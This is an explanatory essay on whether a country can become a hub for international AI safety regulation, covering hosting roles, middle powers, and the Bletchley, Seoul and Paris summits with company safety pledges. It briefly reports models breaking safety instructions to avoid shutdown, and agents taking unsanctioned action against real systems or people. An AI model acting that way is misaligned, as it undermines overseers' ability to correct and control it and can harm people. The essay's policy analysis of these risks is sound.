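# Can a country become a hub for international AI safety regulation, and what would the role require?

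## What it would mean to be the home of AI safety regulation

On 12 June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, opened the London Tech Week conference with a speech about making the country the best place in the world to start and grow technology companies. He also said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). International AI safety regulation means rules, followed across borders, that aim to keep the most capable AI systems from causing severe harm. These rules come from several sources. Governments negotiate them at summits and in the United Nations, engineers write some of them as technical standards, and a few legislatures pass laws that apply to foreign companies.

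Sunak's offer was specific and fairly small. He put £100 million into an expert taskforce, which he said was more than any other government was spending on AI safety. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety, and Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety later that year. The taskforce was a research unit, which the UK government said in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* it had modelled on its pandemic Vaccine Taskforce. The word "regulation" occurs once in the speech, in the sentence about the geographical home. Sunak did not propose a regulator, a bill, or a power to make companies hand over a model or hold one back.

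Larger ideas had circulated in the days before. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, relayed a report in *The Times* that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear watchdog in Vienna. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*, a preview of his trip to Washington that week, listed a plan for the summit, an IAEA-style watchdog, and an international research body under CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Joe Biden said at the White House on 8 June that the United States was looking to Britain to lead in putting together "a group of nations" that autumn (*The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, 2023). Of the three proposals, only the summit remained in the speech four days later. Unlike a summit, which needs a venue and invitations, a watchdog needs a treaty, a staff,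 and states willing to let inspectors in.

### Frontier AI and its makers

The rules would cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions or do research, while a narrow system does one job. Very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier", and the panel found that development is more concentrated at the top, with American and Chinese companies developing almost all the leading general-purpose models. Computing power is also concentrated in these two countries.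 The United States has 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and the rest of the world has 10%.

So any third country that became the home of these rules would be hosting regulation of an industry that mostly operates elsewhere. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though DeepMind's owner is American.

"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers misuse, where people use a model for cyberattacks, fraud or making biological weapons, and loss of control, where a system acts against its instructions and people cannot reliably correct it. The United Nations panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, will obey their instructions, and it cited laboratory cases in which models broke safety instructions to avoid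 being shut down. AI law also covers privacy, copyright and bias, and a country could write many of the world's rules on those subjects without regulating safety in this sense. The boundary is loose in practice. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, an analysis from a London think tank on finance, counts misinformation and economic equity among the concerns of the first national AI safety institutes.

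### Declarations, standards, laws and treaties

A declaration is the lightest instrument this work produces. States endorse shared aims but face no legal consequences for ignoring them. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the Bletchley Declaration, the main product of Sunak's November 2023 summit, as a statement of intent. The code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 group of rich democracies issued two days before the summit is voluntary guidance. Declarations, guidelines and pledges that states or companies adopt without legal obligation are called soft law.

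A technical standard is a published specification for how to build, test or manage something. Companies can ignore it until a law or a contract requires it. After that, a firm's right to sell its product can depend on a document that engineers drafted.

Domestic law binds anyone within a state's jurisdiction, and usually comes with a regulator and penalties. For example, the powers of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, under the Online Safety Act include fining companies a share of their global turnover, holding senior managers liable, and disrupting services, according to an Ofcom director quoted by Frank. Those powers cover some uses of AI, such as deepfakes and AI-generated search results, but not how a company trains a frontier model.

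A treaty binds only states that accept it, and signing is normally not enough. A state must also ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound, and the treaty enters into force after a set number of ratifications. Even then, the duty usually falls on governments, which must pass their own laws before companies have any obligation. For a treaty negotiated in London or Geneva to bind a developer in San Francisco, the United States would have to ratify it and, in most cases, legislate.

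### Five roles under one word

A country is a hub for AI safety rules when much of the work of making them passes through it. It can do that work in five roles, which have very different powers.

A **summit host** draws up the guest list, sets the agenda and usually drafts the closing text. It has convening power, which means it can bring together the states and companies that matter, but it can't oblige them to do anything. The UK government's stated purpose for the 2023 meeting, in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, was to "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor" the most significant risks, and any guest could decline to agree. Sunak compared the summit to COP, the yearly UN climate conference. The comparison overstates the summit's standing, because COP is a meeting of the parties to a treaty already in force and the AI summit had no treaty. A host also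 depends on who comes. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on AI guardrails through its 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, but that it needs the United States and China on board.

**Seat of an organisation.** The country gives an international body a permanent address. They sign a headquarters agreement, a treaty that sets the terms for immunities, premises, taxes and entry for delegates. Most of the treaty's obligations fall on the host, which has to admit delegates it may dislike and keep its police out of the building. The organisation's members decide what it requires of anyone. China is pursuing this role. In July 2026, Russia, Brazil and 27 other states signed the agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation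 body* (2026). South Korea is at an earlier stage, where its government has budgeted 500 million won to choose a site for a "Global AI Hub" that would attract the AI functions of UN bodies, according to 박 (2026), in *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화*.

A **technical tester** examines models, works out what they can do and how their safeguards fail, and tells governments. Sunak's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023, and the UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, called this testing body a "new global hub". A tester cannot compel anyone to cooperate unless a law gives it a right of access. The United Nations panel found that, apart from some legally required disclosures, government experts mainly receive the testing data that developers choose to share.

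A **standard-setter** writes the specifications, or leads the committees that do. Its power depends on others, since a standard binds a company only when a law or contract refers to it. CSIS gives a US example from 2023, when the AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, had the task of turning NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk into technical guidance that could support binding rules from federal agencies.

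**Exporter of its own law.** An exporter regulates what companies sell in its market, and foreign firms comply because they want the customers. If a firm finds it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere than to run separate products, the rule spreads to places that never adopted it, which is called the Brussels effect after the EU's experience. Under EU law, providers of high-risk AI systems on the European market will have to report serious incidents, wherever they are based. This is the only role in which a country can oblige a foreign company on its own authority.

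The roles are easily separated. Vienna houses the IAEA, but the agency's member states write its rules, and Austria is one member among more than 170. The EU can set duties for American and Chinese developers without hosting a summit or an organisation. Even convening and hosting can be separate. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Switzerland hosted the meeting, but the UN issued the invitations. In the same six weeks or so, the G7 met AI executives at Évian in France, and China prepared two AI conferences of its own, so no single country did all the convening.

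Sunak's speech was a bid for Britain to be host and tester. Press reports, including one from the South African broadcaster eNCA, said he was also pitching London as the seat of a future global regulator. Nobody in the British government was offering to export a law. OMFIF later described Britain as seeking a central place in the world's discussion of safety, without an immediate interest in creating obligations for AI firms.

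Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, has renewed the bid and added standard-setting to hosting and testing. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, he set out to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the G20 presidency, with human control over AI systems as its core principle. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. The government still wants international agreement before dedicated legislation at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Other governments are asking for more than a compact. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission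 want mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body, which would need a host country.

### How to tell whether a hub works

A hub succeeds to the extent that the norms made through it are binding or demonstrably change conduct. Governments count delegations, signatures and new buildings, which are easy to count, but these are a poor measure of success because they can all increase while the companies that train frontier models carry on as before.

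A binding norm is a rule that its subjects are legally obliged to follow, under a treaty or domestic law. The evidence for one is mostly on the public record: a text that sets out duties and not only aims, a list of ratifications, a date of entry into force, a statute that applies the duties to companies, and a regulator that can punish a breach. How much the ratifications matter depends on where frontier developers are based. If thirty states with no frontier developers ratified a strict treaty on training frontier models, the treaty would be legally binding but would apply to almost nobody.

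An influential norm has no legal force but measurably changes what states or companies do. This is harder to show, because it takes a record of conduct before and after the norm and some reason to think the norm caused the change. For the access that the three companies promised Sunak, useful evidence would go beyond the promise itself to cover which models they handed over, how long before release, what the testers could examine, and whether a company ever delayed or altered a model because of what the testers found.

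Commercial incentives could also explain why companies test their models carefully. In the CSIS debrief, Frank argues that the market already rewards safe AI, since customers will not pay for a chatbot that turns abusive. If he is right, people may credit a summit pledge for testing that companies would have done anyway. Comparing companies that signed with companies that did not would help, but the comparison will always be rough because there are so few frontier developers.

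Frank also thinks that norms can have the practical effect of laws. His example is UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer that faced public outrage and a lawsuit after news reports that it had used algorithms to pressure staff to end patients' coverage. Other healthcare companies, he writes, "will likely think twice" before doing the same. This forecast may well be right, but the disapproval would count as an influential norm only if it affected what those companies did next.

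Hubs also pose a particular difficulty, because a norm can change conduct even when the country claiming credit for it contributed little. If companies make a pledge in one country and repeat it a few months later in another, the second country has only hosted a ceremony, unless it also added signatories or tightened the terms.

Much of this evidence does not exist yet. The United Nations panel found dozens of governance instruments in use across the world but very little measurement of whether they work. For much of AI's soft law, no one yet knows whether it has changed anyone's behaviour.

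## Why governments want the role

Governments are bidding for the role without waiting for that evidence. None of them has published a complete argument for doing so, but the same reasoning runs through their speeches and budgets. It has five premises:

1. Frontier AI risks cross borders, so states need common rules.
2. Common rules need a recognised place and a convenor.
3. The host gains influence over the content of the rules.
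4. The gain from hosting exceeds the cost.
5. A country other than the United States or China can fill the place.

Premises 1 and 2 are reasons for a hub to exist somewhere, but a government could accept both and let another country host it. To seek the role, a government must also believe that it would benefit from hosting and that its country is eligible.

### From shared risks to common rules

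A developer sets a model's abilities during training, and every product built on the model inherits them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce such images, and people can produce them wherever the model is available. A government that can regulate only domestic companies can do little about a model trained abroad.

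AI safety rules may not need every state's agreement. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so rules in those two countries might be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would make the United States and China the first members of its executive council. Other states might join if they had significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The proposal favors few parties on the grounds that a small group can respond faster. Most of the world would then live under rules it had no part in writing. That gives other governments a good reason to want a wider forum, though it doesn't show that a wider forum would produce better rules.

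### Focal points and rival forums

There are many places to discuss AI. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a paradox in which frameworks multiply while only a few states continuously take part in the most significant ones. He cites a 2023 survey that found 47 proposals for new global AI institutions. Csernatoni (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thought the competition to set the agenda often looked more like "governance spectacle" than effective regulation.

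The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people settle on the same option without an agreement. He asked people in New Haven where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. A majority picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone picked noon. The booth has no special merit as a meeting place, but each person expected the other to think of it. A focal point is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

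In a simple game with invented numbers, Britain, China and India must each send their only senior AI delegation to a forum in London, Geneva or Shanghai. A forum produces useful rules only if all three delegations attend. If they do, each government gains 10, and otherwise each gains nothing. Only three of the 27 possible combinations of choices put everyone in the same city, so governments choosing at random would succeed one time in nine, and each would gain about 1.1 on average.

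Now suppose that London has held a well-attended meeting. Each government thinks that each of the others has a 60% chance of returning to London and a 20% chance of going to each of the other two cities. The expected value of sending a delegation to London is 10 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6, compared with 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for Geneva or Shanghai. Each of the other governments is three times as likely to choose London as either alternative, but going there is worth nine times as much because both of them have to attend. All three governments therefore go to London, which makes them more confident that the others will return next time. An early host has this advantage even if its city is no better a venue than the others.

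A split is just as stable. If the delegations end up in three different cities, all of them get nothing. No government can fix this by moving alone, because even if it joined one of the others, the third would still be elsewhere.

Prestige can cause such a split. Suppose the Chinese government gains 12 from running its own forum, even if no other government attends. It will stay in Shanghai whatever the others do, and their best response is to join it there, so one government that refuses to move can create a focal point. But if the British government also gains 12 from its own forum, the two never meet, and India gets nothing wherever it goes. The competing meetings of summer 2026, in which Brookings saw a widening divide between the United States and China, look much like this second case.

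A forum can achieve something without full attendance. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argues that "splintering to scale" is preferable in a fragmented world. On this view, smaller groups make progress on separate problems, such as technical standards for safety or "red lines" for unacceptable risks like bioterrorism, without a single large meeting. One example is the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings together scientists from many countries, including China, with no national prestige at stake. If enough of the work can proceed this way, being the one recognised hub is worth much less.

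Geneva has the strongest claim to already be a focal point. In *Geneva to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, GGBA, an agency that promotes investment in the region, bases the city's case on the institutions already there. They include the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that runs the yearly AI for Good summit. In July 2026 the UN's Global Dialogue took place alongside AI for Good and a third UN forum, on the information society, as the Swiss government pointed out. A delegation that came for one could attend all three. The dialogue drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

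An established venue may also matter most in an emergency. Schwab and colleagues summarise a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If that is right, one reason to host is to be the obvious place for governments to coordinate when the crisis comes.

### What hosts say they want

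A host controls the agenda and the first draft, which in principle gives it influence, though other delegations can amend the draft or decline to attend. Companies and civil society now attend most of these forums, but Natorski finds that states still make the decisive choices in setting agendas and in negotiating and implementing agreements. The host therefore has to persuade other governments, and most of the benefits that governments mention when they bid have little to do with influencing other states.

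**Prestige.** China's president, Xi Jinping, called the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai a major move to "answer the call of the Global South" and unite the international community. He predicted that it would be a milestone in the history of AI (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The statement presents China as a leader of developing countries, a status it can claim even if the organisation never restricts an AI model.

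Swiss statements put more weight on investment and talent. The government wants its 2027 summit to position the country as "a dynamic research and innovation hub", according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* (2026), from the industry association digitalswitzerland, presents the summit as a chance to advertise a "modern digital host state". The official aims also include influence, as the summit lets Switzerland play an active role in shaping the international debate, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. In South Korea, local governments are already competing, much as they might for a factory, to host the Global AI Hub and the UN functions it is meant to attract.

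Learning about risks early is mainly a British motive. Sunak announced access to AI models for this purpose in 2023, and the institute he founded does find risks early. In July 2026, it reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But the institute learns about risks by testing models, which a country could do without hosting a summit.

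One motive is **protection against rules written by others**, though governments rarely put it so bluntly. They usually claim to speak for countries that the existing process leaves out. India's reputation as host of the February 2026 summit in Delhi rests on such a claim. At a joint press appearance with Narendra Modi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, credited India with "exceptional leadership in amplifying underrepresented voices", especially those of the Global South (Free Press Journal, *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership*, 2026). This was a compliment from the next host, not a statement of Indian policy, but it describes the standing that India gained. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, similarly said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

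A host can gain prestige and investment even if the meeting produces no rules, so hosting can be worth the cost to a government that gains no influence. The cost of a summit is also modest. The Geneva summit should cost nearly six million francs, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). This helps explain why so many governments bid, and a bid is therefore weak evidence that a government expects to shape the rules.

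### Free-riding, and who gets to host

If a forum in Geneva produced rules that made frontier models safer, every country would benefit, including those that contributed nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good and expect states to provide too little of it, because each would like to free-ride, or benefit while others contribute.

Prestige and investment can give a state a reason to host when its share of the common benefit is less than the cost. Suppose common rules are worth 5 to each of 20 states and hosting costs 12. The states would gain 100 in total, but the host would pay 12 and receive only 5, so every state waits for another to host. If the host also receives 8 in prestige and investment that no other state gets, it gains 13 for a cost of 12, so a state is willing to volunteer.

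The free-riding argument does not explain the supply of venues well in 2026, when Britain, China, Switzerland and South Korea are all pursuing some version of the role. The benefits a host gains for itself also attract its rivals, so forums multiply. Free-riding better describes contributions that require a larger sacrifice, such as giving up a trade advantage to get a rule accepted, because the prestige of a summit does not make up for the loss.

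Poorer countries have a different complaint, which is that they attend international meetings on AI more often than they host them. The five hosts of the main summit series, counting Geneva in 2027, are Britain, South Korea, France, India and Switzerland, and only India belongs to the Global South. Participation in treaty negotiations is also uneven. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European countries, helped to negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. Five were Latin American, and Schwab and colleagues found none from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the negotiating committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

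Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, connect this inequality to resources. Countries with computing power, researchers and large companies dominate the setting of norms, and others then have to conform to frameworks that may suit them badly. Okolo and Raji also see a countertrend in regional work, such as the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024. How unequal hosting looks depends partly on whether one counts China as part of the Global South. China speaks for the group in Shanghai but has resources that no other member can match. Switzerland has promised to make the participation of developing countries a theme in 2027, which would improve their position as participants but not as hosts.

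### The middle-power argument

The remaining premise is that a third country can serve as the hub. The Atlas Institute (2025) makes a modest version of this claim, that middle powers cannot match the superpowers in computing or data, but some may become convening hubs for international collaboration. A middle power may have capable officials, established institutions and good relations with both the United States and China. It can also offer a venue where neither country has to accept the other as host.

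"Middle power" is a disputed term. Scholars of international relations have defined it by military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and how states describe themselves. Here it means a state, other than the United States and China, with real diplomatic or technical weight, but writers on AI define it differently. Anton Leicht, in *What AI Summits Are For*, uses it for countries that lack frontier AI development but have enough economic, institutional or strategic capacity to matter far beyond their borders.

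Schwab and colleagues include any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can affect how people use models through its market, regional influence or regulation. This is broader than the usual emphasis on advanced economies. Kenya and Nigeria qualify, and their draft bills place some of the most demanding duties in the study on AI providers. Britain is also included, but it fits the definition only if Google DeepMind is treated as part of its American owner. The group ranges from Taiwan, with its semiconductor industry, to Peru, so its members have no common source of bargaining power.

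In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, an essay from January 2026, Leicht rejects the reasoning behind much of the AI safety movement's policy work in middle powers. Members of the movement have promoted regulation in Europe, lobbied governments to press Washington and Beijing, and looked for signatories to a treaty, hoping in each case to influence American and Chinese developers through middle powers. He thinks this approach was always weak and no longer works.

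His main example is the EU AI Act. The EU has delayed its enforcement several times, and he expects that a developer facing a truly burdensome requirement would enlist the US government to escape it. He also argues from history that laws that use market access to change foreign companies work best when officials settle them quietly and firms build habits of compliance before politicians notice. He thinks the EU's data protection law succeeded this way. AI is now a prominent issue everywhere, so opposition starts early. He thinks the United Nations has no real power to act against the wishes of a major state.

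Leicht also argues that the attempt does harm. Americans who support safety rules have to answer the charge that they are importing European ideas, while middle-power governments distrust advisers who want them to use their scarce leverage for the world's benefit. Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI risk, published a plan in which middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to stop dangerous development. Leicht credits the two groups with being honest about what coercion would require. But the plan has an acute free-riding problem, because any participant would have much to gain by defecting, and he considers it impossible to win support for.

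Leicht wants middle powers to work on what they can control, such as defences against criminals who use AI and an economic strategy for when revenue moves from local workers to American companies. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Countries can do this and still host summits. Leicht went to the Delhi summit expecting no international governance from it, but he valued it as a place to share information and make deals. In his view, hosting can bring a country business and better national policy, but not influence over how Americans and Chinese train their models.

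He allows that middle powers could affect AI development again if they became strong enough. Reed, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that he wants allied democracies to build frontier models together, for about $500 billion over four years. A country in such an alliance would no longer be a middle power by his definition.

Much of this critique concerns attempts to force developers to change, which a convenor does not do. If Washington and Beijing came to want an agreement for their own reasons, they would still need a venue, tests that both accepted and a channel for reporting incidents. A third country could prepare all of these in advance. Schwab and colleagues take roughly this position. They accept that middle powers acting individually cannot write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, but think they can build the systems needed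 to put such treaties into operation. This is the best reply to the critique, but it saves only a reduced version of the premise, because those systems are useful only if the two leading powers decide to use them.

### What twenty middle powers have enacted

Schwab and colleagues also searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the European Union in June and July 2026 to see what these governments have put into their own rules. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI that dealt with assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, or reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 instruments, and recorded where a completed search found nothing.

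Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of the four subjects, so there is broad agreement on what needs attention. There is much less law. Only 85 provisions, or 22%, are binding. The EU has 26 of them and Brazil 18, and ten jurisdictions have none. The record of four governments that have hosted a summit, or are preparing to, shows how little hosting has to do with legislating:

| Country | Instruments | Binding provisions | Whom the binding provisions reach |
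|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 12 | Those covered by two laws on online safety and crime; no duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 | AI businesses, including developers |
| India | 9 | 1 | Online intermediaries |
| Switzerland | 1 | 0 | Nobody |

Switzerland, the next host, has less than almost any other country in the study. An expert who reviewed the Swiss results said this is because Switzerland relies on the EU's law, which applies beyond the EU's borders.

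The same gap exists in model evaluation, where the study found 136 provisions. Six are binding, and only two require a model's developer to do anything. One is in the EU AI Act and the other is Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, although the paper's abstract mentions only the EU. Ninety of the 136 allow or require developers and users to assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings.

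These numbers support Leicht in one respect, since few middle powers have tried to bind developers at all. But with so few attempts, the numbers cannot show that binding rules from outside would fail. The only real tests are the EU's and South Korea's rules, and both are recent.

The counts also have limits. The study's categories come partly from EU law, which favors the EU, and they cover what texts require rather than what people do. Japan, for example, has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read a ministry's guidance as an order.

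A convenor would find the least agreement on the most serious risks. Four jurisdictions have texts that address loss of control, but no two of the texts share a threshold or a trigger. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about kill switches and limits on self-replication. Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances.

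## What the AI summits have given their hosts

The best-known attempt to build agreement on those risks is the summit series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The series has no treaty, formal membership or permanent staff, so each host has been able to run its summit almost entirely as it chose. The summits' record is therefore a fairly good guide to what a country can achieve through convening power alone.

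### What a host controls

Hosts have made full use of their control over the guest list, the agenda and the first draft, and they also pick the date. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host's priorities.

A summit gives ministries and companies a deadline, and a promise made at one summit can be due by the next. Velasco and colleagues credit these recurring deadlines with turning early discussions into firm commitments. Sherpas, the officials who negotiate for a head of government, can also use the publicity around a leaders' summit to get commitments from the guests.

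Hosts save announcements for the summits, but guests can do the same. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, announced a US AI Safety Institute in a speech in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit, according to CSIS. Britain announced its own institute a day later.

A host cannot make participants sign commitments or keep them, and the host of the next summit decides whether anyone will follow up on them.

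### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain wanted a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for continuing to work on them, and safety measures for companies to adopt. It also hoped to promote joint research and show beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement published a week after the summit.

The British government invited the European Union and 27 countries, including China. The attendees included Harris, Ursula von der Leyen for the EU and António Guterres for the United Nations, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). All the invited governments joined Britain in endorsing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberate or accidental, and resolved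 to hold more summits, but left each country free to make its own policies. CSIS still considered it a real gain that the United States and China had endorsed the same description of the danger.

Britain invited fewer participants on the second day. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, but not China, met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to discuss testing. Sunak called the participants "like-minded", according to the Oman Observer's *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*. The smaller group let Britain obtain a more practical text, in addition to the broad one it had agreed with China.

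The text on testing was weaker than the UK government made it sound. Ministers told Parliament that they had secured a joint agreement to test frontier models before and after release. The government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of the session, says that governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, and to share results where they can do so safely. It contains no timetable for the other governments and no penalty for a company that declines. A host that writes the record of a meeting can also choose how to describe it afterwards, so the text is a better guide than the host's description.

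The two lasting outputs of Bletchley were Britain's AI Safety Institute and a scientific report, now called the International AI Safety Report, that Britain commissioned from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain had also asked companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and seven did.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ministers met in person, while the smaller group of leaders from Bletchley's second day met online. Britain had announced it as a "mini virtual summit", an interim meeting before the next full one in France, but it produced the most specific promises of the series.

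South Korea wanted to add innovation and inclusion to safety as goals of AI governance, and the Seoul summit adopted all three. The country's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, also used the closing statement to promote low-power AI chips. At Bletchley he had called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations, but the Seoul agreements did not create one.

Governments agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Each threshold would be a level of capability at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards, for instance by helping someone acquire a chemical weapon or evading human oversight. The governments aimed to have proposals ready for discussion before the French summit.

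Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed this statement. The signatories included Mexico and New Zealand, though neither had been at Bletchley. Brazil, Ireland and China did not sign, although Chinese officials and companies had attended in person. China later signed the declaration in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. A country's signature at one summit is therefore weak evidence that it will sign at the next.

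### What the companies promised in Seoul

On the first day, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the most important of the eight commitments. Signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to describe what they will do if a model reaches one. They promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot reduce the risk below the threshold.

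That last promise is stronger than anything governments accepted at these summits. But it has a large loophole, because each company sets its own thresholds and can keep the promise by choosing ones that its models are unlikely to reach.

The companies also promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out these thresholds and procedures, before the Paris summit of February 2025. Four more joined just before the deadline, bringing the total to twenty. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, they were the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

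A month after Paris, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is an American non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models. The twelve included ten of the original sixteen signatories, plus Magic and Nvidia. The other eight were:

- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, all from China
- Mistral AI, from France
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates
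- Inflection AI, from the United States
- IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices
- Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices

The number then stopped rising. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still counted eight companies that had not met the pledge in November 2025, and the same companies were missing from the running list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December. Host governments have not secured full compliance even from companies based in their own countries. Those that fell short include Mistral, a French company that missed a deadline set for the Paris summit; Samsung, from South Korea, where companies made the pledge; and the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028.

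Three of the twelve companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had adopted frameworks before Seoul, and the commitments drew on them, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out. So at most nine companies published because of the pledge. Even a few would be a real effect for a text without legal force, and the pledge's deadline makes that more plausible. But Magic and Nvidia signed late, which suggests that a company could prepare a framework first and sign afterwards.

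Reviewers have not been impressed by the contents of the published frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed all twelve for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and gave them low scores. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries with longer experience of dangerous technology, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural in a young field, and companies may reasonably object to being compared with industries that have had decades to practise. Their other criticism, which doesn't depend on that comparison, is that the commitments are so vague that an outsider could hardly predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards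 whether it had kept its word.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), which argues for independent checks, also found that outsiders often cannot tell whether developers follow their own frameworks. By May 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. The Seoul pledge therefore meets part of the test for an influential norm. It probably changed what several companies published, but nobody has shown that it changed how they train or release models. Legislators have since begun to refer to the frameworks in law.

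### Paris, February 2025

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and invited far more countries. Shortly beforehand, Velasco and colleagues expected more than 90. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* lists guests including American vice-president JD Vance, Chinese vice-premier Zhang Guoqing, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind.

The French government mainly wanted investment from the Paris summit, and got it. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then announced a €200 billion European fund. The money for France and the philanthropic commitments were the summit's most concrete results.

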